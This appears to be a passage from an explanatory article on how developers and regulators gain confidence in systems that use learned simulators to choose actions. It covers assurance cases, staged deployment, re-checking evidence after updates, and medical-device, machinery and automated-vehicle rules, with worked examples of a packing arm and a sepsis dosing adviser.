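The "+1" is that confidence in all of this should match the software's contribution to the overall risk.

Systems that simulate alternatives make each principle harder to satisfy. Complete requirements are hard to write for a busy warehouse or hospital ward. Zou and colleagues call this problem a semantic gap and hope to close it with causal models. Breaking requirements down can lose their intent. For the AI Clinician, "do not leave shock untreated" became a blood pressure threshold that some patients could safely be below. Testing a learned simulator shows only that it meets a requirement in the cases tested. The planner can also cause hazardous behaviour by exploiting the simulator's errors.

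It is also unclear how much confidence is enough. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *4.3 Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour*, this is a subjective judgement, although standards guide it in some fields. The page lists its practical guidance as "To be determined".

### Confirmation bias and paper compliance

Critics object that people who write an assurance case set out to support a conclusion they already want. A team that has spent two years on a robot may notice evidence that it is safe and explain away the rest. The team may then complete the document as a formality after making the real decisions. SCSC warns against a "process-dependent, paper-reliant, 'box-ticking' safety culture" and notes that a bias towards supporting evidence can reduce confidence in a case's conclusions. A case may also begin with claims that have no evidence yet, and without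 critical review these can become self-fulfilling.

Independent reviewers can challenge the case, which helps if they can ask for new tests and their pay does not depend on approval. But they may still accept a well-written argument too easily. A company can measure this by planting errors in a copy of the case. If reviewers find seven out of ten planted errors, they probably miss a fair share of the real ones too.

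Another reply is to make defeaters an explicit part of the case. SCSC recommends that developers look for counter-evidence and include arguments against their own claims. Festor and colleagues did something similar by listing a caveat for each hazard, such as the lack of a clear threshold for low blood pressure. However, a biased team could still choose to list only the defeaters it can easily answer. This is harder if someone outside the team writes them and the team says in advance which test result would make it withdraw a claim.

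Operating data can also correct a biased case, because the developers don't control what happens, although they do decide what to record. If warehouse operators log only injuries, they will learn very little about an arm that injures someone once in 100,000 hours. If they also log every time the scanner stops the arm, they could check within weeks whether dangerous plans really occur less than once in 1,000 grasps. For the sepsis adviser, operating data can't replace a trial, because deaths are common but hard to attribute to the advice.

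The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust an assurance case that only its authors have examined. Without an assurance case, though, the same biased people would still make the decision, and outsiders would find it harder to see what they had assumed.

### Staged deployment

Developers can limit the harm from a wrong assurance case by deploying the system in stages. The packing arm might first plan grasps without moving, then work in a fenced area with dummies, then move slowly near people with an attendant at the stop button, and finally work normally at one table before other sites adopt it. Each stage needs its own top claim, covering a narrower operating domain than the final claim, and a result that would halt progress. A clinical program follows a similar sequence from silent running to a randomised trial.

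Rushby explains how much confidence each stage can justify. With no prior grounds for confidence, completing m jobs without a failure gives only weak confidence in the next m. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of completing another m jobs without a failure would be about 50%, and another 10m about 9%.

Now suppose that the design and test evidence gives 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, each job fails with probability p. After m successes, the chance of completing another 10m jobs is

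[0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)¹¹ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ᵐ].

Even for the worst value of p, this is about 93%. A team could therefore go from 500 hours to 5,000 and then to 50,000, using each stage to justify the next. The calculation shows why an assurance case is useful even when its evidence is incomplete. But if initial confidence is 50%, the worst-case figure falls to about 60%. An initial confidence of 90% is hard to justify for a system that relies on a learned simulator, and Rushby expects lower initial confidence for self-driving cars than for aircraft.

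Early stages can also miss rare situations. Rushby mentions a set of traffic scenarios in which 26 covered half of all pedestrian accidents and 5,287 covered the other half. A system could handle every common scenario during a pilot and still be unprepared for most of the set.

### When a change invalidates earlier evidence

A small change can break an assurance argument if it removes an assumption the argument depends on. Rushby describes how Boeing designed a system called MCAS to push down the nose of the 737 MAX in rare, extreme manoeuvres. MCAS originally needed two signals, the angle of the wing to the airflow and the force on the aircraft. Boeing later extended it to less extreme manoeuvres and removed the force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could trigger it in ordinary flight. This appears to have led to two fatal crashes. As far as Rushby knew, the software met its requirements.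 But the requirements had changed, and the earlier reasons for thinking them safe no longer applied.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose software that links each claim to its evidence. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the software reopens the claims that depend on it. After an update, engineers classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain and plan new evidence, starting with the claims that matter most for safety or take the least effort to recheck. So far, they have built only the part that covers design, using a nuclear inspection robot as an example, so the response to real failures and updates remains untested.

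If the packing arm's developers retrain its simulator, they could classify their evidence as follows:

| Evidence | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Valid, unless the arm can now make new kinds of movement |
| Real results for random grasps | Valid for testing the new simulator, unless it learned from those same grasps |
| Predicted and real success for chosen grasps | Invalid, because the planner may choose different grasps |
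| Staged approaches to the scanner | Valid, if the scanner, top speed and stopping distance are the same |
| Hours of operation without injury | Uncertain, because they describe the old version |

A new simulator that is more accurate on average may still be worse for a few grasps, and the planner may choose those grasps, so the better average doesn't justify keeping the old evidence. But the developers don't always have to start again. They can run the planner with both versions on the same recorded scenes and see how often its choices differ.

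Suppose the old version completed 3,000 grasps without a dangerous plan, which implies that at most 0.1% of its plans are dangerous, and that the new version chooses differently in 2% of scenes. In the worst case, all the new choices are dangerous, and the limit rises to 2.1%. If the developers test 150 of the new choices and find no problems, at most 2% of them are dangerous, which adds only 2% × 2% = 0.04% to the original limit. These 150 tests therefore bring the limit down to 0.14%, close to what the original 3,000 grasps established, provided that the recorded scenes still represent the arm's work.

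This shortcut works less well for a sepsis adviser. If a retrained version gives a different recommendation from the old one in 2% of decisions, a patient who needs 18 decisions over three days has a 30% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁸) of receiving at least one different recommendation. A trial of the old version would provide little evidence about almost a third of such patients, and the hospital can't test the new doses 150 times to check whether they are safe.

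## What regulators and standards require before deployment

A company must meet legal conditions before it can sell a medical device, a machine or an automated car, so developers do not decide alone how much evidence is enough. Standards and official guidance describe ways to meet these conditions. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a developer who ignores one usually has to show in some other way that the product is safe. The most detailed method for judging a simulator comes from the medical device field.

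### How V&V 40 works

*Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually known as V&V 40, is a voluntary standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) that covers physics-based models used with medical devices. A March brochure from ASME (2026) still links to the 2018 edition, under the new name VVUQ 40.

The standard does not explain how to run a test. It helps developers decide how much testing a model needs, given how heavily people will rely on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, describe the steps:

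1. State the question of interest, meaning the decision the model will help with. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. "Will this implant resist fatigue fracture under the heaviest load we expect?" is specific enough.
2. State the context of use: what the model represents, how its results will help answer the question, and what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision, compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision.
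4. Set a goal for each of 13 credibility factors, ideally before collecting data. One factor is the number of samples in the validation experiment, which could be one, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion. A higher model risk calls for a more demanding goal.
5. Gather the evidence and compare it with the goals. If it falls short, the developer can run more tests, improve the model or give it a smaller role.

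The same model can need different amounts of evidence depending on how it is used. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes two contexts of use for one simulation. In one, the simulation is the only evidence for a design change. In the other, engineers also test the plates on a bench, and the decision depends mainly on those tests.

Relying heavily on a model can carry little risk. Parvinian and colleagues point out that a researcher may rely entirely on a model to choose the next laboratory experiment, but a wrong prediction there wastes only time and money.

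### One simulator with two uses

Suppose a company has a simulator of how blood pressure responds to norepinephrine. Its engineers first use the simulator to design a pump that raises or lowers the dose by a simple rule. Later, they want to put the simulator inside the pump to compare several doses for each patient and choose one.

| | Designing the pump | Choosing a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which control rule should go on to animal tests? | Which dose should this patient get now? |
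| Other evidence | Bench, animal and human tests of the finished pump | Nothing that would correct the choice before the patient gets the dose |
| Model influence | Low to medium | High |
| Consequence of a wrong answer | Delay and redesign | Injury or death |
| What the simulator must get right | The range of responses among real patients | This patient's response to each dose under comparison |

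A simulator can be good enough for designing a dosing rule and still choose bad doses. Suppose one unit of the drug raises blood pressure by 5 mmHg in half of patients and by 15 mmHg in the other half, and the simulated patients have the same mix. Engineers can use the simulated patients to find a rule that works for both groups by increasing the dose in small steps and stopping at the target blood pressure.

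A new patient needs a blood pressure rise of 20 mmHg, and nobody knows which kind of patient this is. The pump gives two units, based on the average response of 10 mmHg per unit. The patient's pressure rises by either 10 or 30 mmHg, so the dose is wrong in both cases, although the simulator is right about the population.

If the pump chooses doses, the company also needs evidence about the doses it might select. Two of the 13 credibility factors cover how relevant the validation tests are to the context of use and whether they checked the outputs the decision depends on. If the company tested the simulator only at low doses, those tests would provide little evidence about a pump that can choose high ones.

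Parvinian and colleagues, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), say that a controller that uses a patient model to choose its next action may need stronger validation than a conventional controller. They reviewed published studies of automated fluid and drug delivery, ventilation and anaesthesia, and found no clear link between how researchers used a model and how rigorously they had tested it. Some studies did not make clear whether the researchers had tested the model on new data or on the data they used to build it.

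### What the FDA's 2023 guidance adds

V&V 40 implicitly assumes that developers can validate a model with controlled bench tests. This works for predicting how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, but no bench test can show how a patient will respond to a drug. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) extends the method to other kinds of evidence. This voluntary guidance has nine steps, which cover defining the model's use, planning the evidence, carrying out the plan, and reporting on it. Developers justify the plan before they start and the results after they finish, and they can ask the agency to comment on the plan before carrying it out.

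In an FDA webinar of the same title, Pathmanathan (2024) listed eight categories of evidence. Some of them are much more useful than others for predicting the effect of a dose that patients rarely receive:

| Evidence | Value for a rarely used dose |
|---|---|
| Code verification: the software solves its equations correctly | None if the equations are wrong |
| Calibration: the model fits known data after tuning | Little beyond the doses in those data |
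| Bench tests | Can show that the pump delivers the dose, but not how the patient responds |
| Comparison with animals or patients | Strong if researchers assigned the dose at random, weaker if doctors chose it |
| Comparison with a population | Can show that the range of responses is realistic, but not how one patient will respond |
| Emergent behaviour: the model reproduces a known effect that nobody built into it | Indirect support for the equations |
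| Plausibility: the equations and assumptions are reasonable | Some support if scientists understand the mechanism well |
| Numerical error and uncertainty under the intended conditions | Can show how precise the prediction is if the equations are right |

The agency recommends that every submission include code verification, an estimate of numerical error, and evidence that the model can reproduce real behaviour. This evidence can come from calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility instead of a validation test, so a developer could follow the recommendation without testing the model at the doses that matter most. Agency reviewers could still find the evidence inadequate.

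The guidance applies to models based on first principles, such as the laws of physics or known physiology, and to the first-principles parts of hybrid models, but not to purely data-driven models. It would cover STAR's equations for glucose and insulin but not the statistical model that predicts how insulin sensitivity will change. A world model like V-JEPA 2 would be entirely outside its scope, as would the AI Clinician's table of probabilities.

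Falling outside the guidance's scope does not exempt a medical product from review. At the webinar, FDA staff advised developers of hybrid models to separate the physics-based part from the rest as far as possible, apply the guidance to that part, and use the agency's other resources for the rest. They hoped to publish more specific guidance on hybrids. Because a planner can exploit a simulator's errors, a developer would also need to test the complete system on the actions it chooses.

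In reply to a participant's question, an agency reviewer said that a company could in theory get approval for a device in the highest risk class using simulation alone. The reviewer added that this would be quite challenging in practice, because the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision would both be at their maximum.

### Simulated patients with diabetes

In January 2008, long before it published the guidance, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of artificial pancreas programs, which read a glucose sensor and control an insulin pump. That April, it allowed researchers to test one of these programs in people based on simulation alone. UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas could revolutionize treatment of type 1 diabetes* reports that this shortened development from several years to six months.

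Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe the simulator and the evidence for it. It had 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), along with models of the errors of three glucose sensors and the behaviour of two insulin pumps. The developers checked that it could reproduce three kinds of data:

- how much a unit of insulin lowers glucose in different children and adults;
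- glucose readings from children in a trial of continuous glucose monitors;
- glucose readings from adults in whom researchers had deliberately induced moderate hypoglycaemia.

Kovatchev and colleagues argued that hundreds of virtual patients would represent the differences between people better than a small animal trial, and could also be used to test extreme situations. The simulator's context of use was narrow. It helped decide whether a program was safe enough to try in people, and the human trial then tested whether the program worked. Kovatchev and colleagues stressed that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients, and called simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute.

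Human trials later showed why this limit mattered. According to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces*, patients in trials of automated insulin control had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual patients did. A program could therefore look safer in simulation than it was.

*The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto et al., 2014) identifies several weaknesses in the 2008 version. The original equations left out the increase in insulin's effect on the body's use of glucose when glucose falls below a certain level. The developers also lacked reliable data on how the model's constants vary among people with diabetes, so they used the variation among adults without diabetes and adjusted the averages, then adjusted them again to create virtual adolescents and children. Adding more virtual patients would not have corrected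 these problems.

The 2013 version models glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and the stronger effect of insulin at low glucose. It also excludes virtual patients with implausible characteristics. Dalla Man and colleagues checked the new model of low glucose against data from an experiment in which researchers lowered the glucose of 32 people with type 1 diabetes step by step to about 2.8 mmol/L. They needed experimental data because ordinary records contain few well-measured episodes of this kind.

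### Clinical software that recommends treatment

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must support a health professional's decision using medical information, without analysing images or signals. The professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software.

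A sepsis adviser would probably not qualify for exemption from FDA device regulation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that professionals making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review a recommendation independently. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 to allow more software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. A program that chooses among 25 dose combinations would be hard to fit into that category, and a doctor would find its simulated outcomes difficult to review at the bedside.

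If the software is a medical device, its developer generally needs clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The evidence required depends on the device's risk. The developer can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, so that retraining within the plan does not need a new application. The legal requirements are binding, but the FDA's guidance on how to meet them is not.

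The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which is also binding, classifies software that informs treatment decisions by how much harm a wrong decision could cause. A program that recommends vasopressor doses would probably be in class III, the highest, because a mistake could kill the patient. An independent organisation must assess such a device before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer must normally carry out a clinical investigation. Like the trials described earlier, such an investigation does not directly test the doses the program rejects.

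The EU's AI Act classes AI in medical devices that need independent assessment as high-risk, and adds duties for its developers. They must manage risks, keep records, achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and use relevant and representative data, though such data can still be confounded. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and make those people aware of automation bias.

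The EU has delayed its duties for high-risk AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation still applies to dosing software in the meantime.

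### Robots and automated vehicles

The EU's Machinery Regulation becomes binding on 20 January 2027, replacing an older directive. Manufacturers must assess and reduce each machine's risks. If a machine's behaviour can evolve through learning, the risk assessment must cover that behaviour, and the machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.

An independent organisation must assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they perform a safety function. In the packing arm described earlier, a conventional scanner stops the arm when someone comes too close and the simulator only ranks grasps, so the manufacturer could argue that the simulator has no safety function. That argument would fail if the arm also relied on the simulator to keep its movements away from people.

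ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard for road vehicles that covers hazards arising without a fault. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can search for the unknown ones in simulation, but will find only those that the simulator can represent.

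ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring, and calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence. A developer whose vehicle uses a learned simulator to choose manoeuvres could therefore include the simulator's limits in that argument.

UN Regulation No. 157, which is binding in countries that apply it, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, particularly for scenarios difficult to test on a track. They must show that the simulation is valid for the scenario and compare its results with physical tests. As the robot studies showed, a high correlation in that comparison would not be enough.

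EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to establish the credibility of their whole set of simulation tools if they use virtual tests to get approval. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether the tools suit the vehicle's operating domain.

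In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, have a safety management system that authorities can audit, and provide evidence that their virtual tests are credible. Like other UN regulations, it would bind manufacturers only after it enters into force, and only in countries that apply it.

### Evidence about actions nobody has tried

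None of these instruments explicitly requires a developer to show that a simulator is right about every action it compares. Several come close:

| Instrument | Status | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| V&V 40 | Voluntary | Judge whether the tests are relevant to the model's use |
| FDA guidance of 2023 | Voluntary | Justify why the evidence is adequate for the model's use |
| US medical device law | Binding | Provide evidence that the device is safe and effective |
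| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Normally carry out a clinical investigation for class III |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with these duties from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices | Use representative data and achieve appropriate accuracy |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Assess risks and keep the machine within its task and movement space |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Look for unknown hazards and support the safety argument with evidence |
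| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding in countries that apply it | Compare virtual tests with physical ones |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for approval of fully automated vehicles | Show that virtual tests are credible for the operating domain |

Requiring credible virtual tests for vehicles can lead to direct evidence, because manufacturers can try many alternative manoeuvres on a track. But the developer of a dosing program could follow the medical guidance and report a good match with hospital records without examining the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

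Regulators could close much of this gap without a new method by applying V&V 40's question of relevance to each action. The developer would list the actions the system can choose and state whether the evidence for each comes from a randomised trial, a staged test, ordinary records or the simulator's equations alone. Reviewers could then ask the developer to block the actions with the weakest evidence, or test them before the system may use them.
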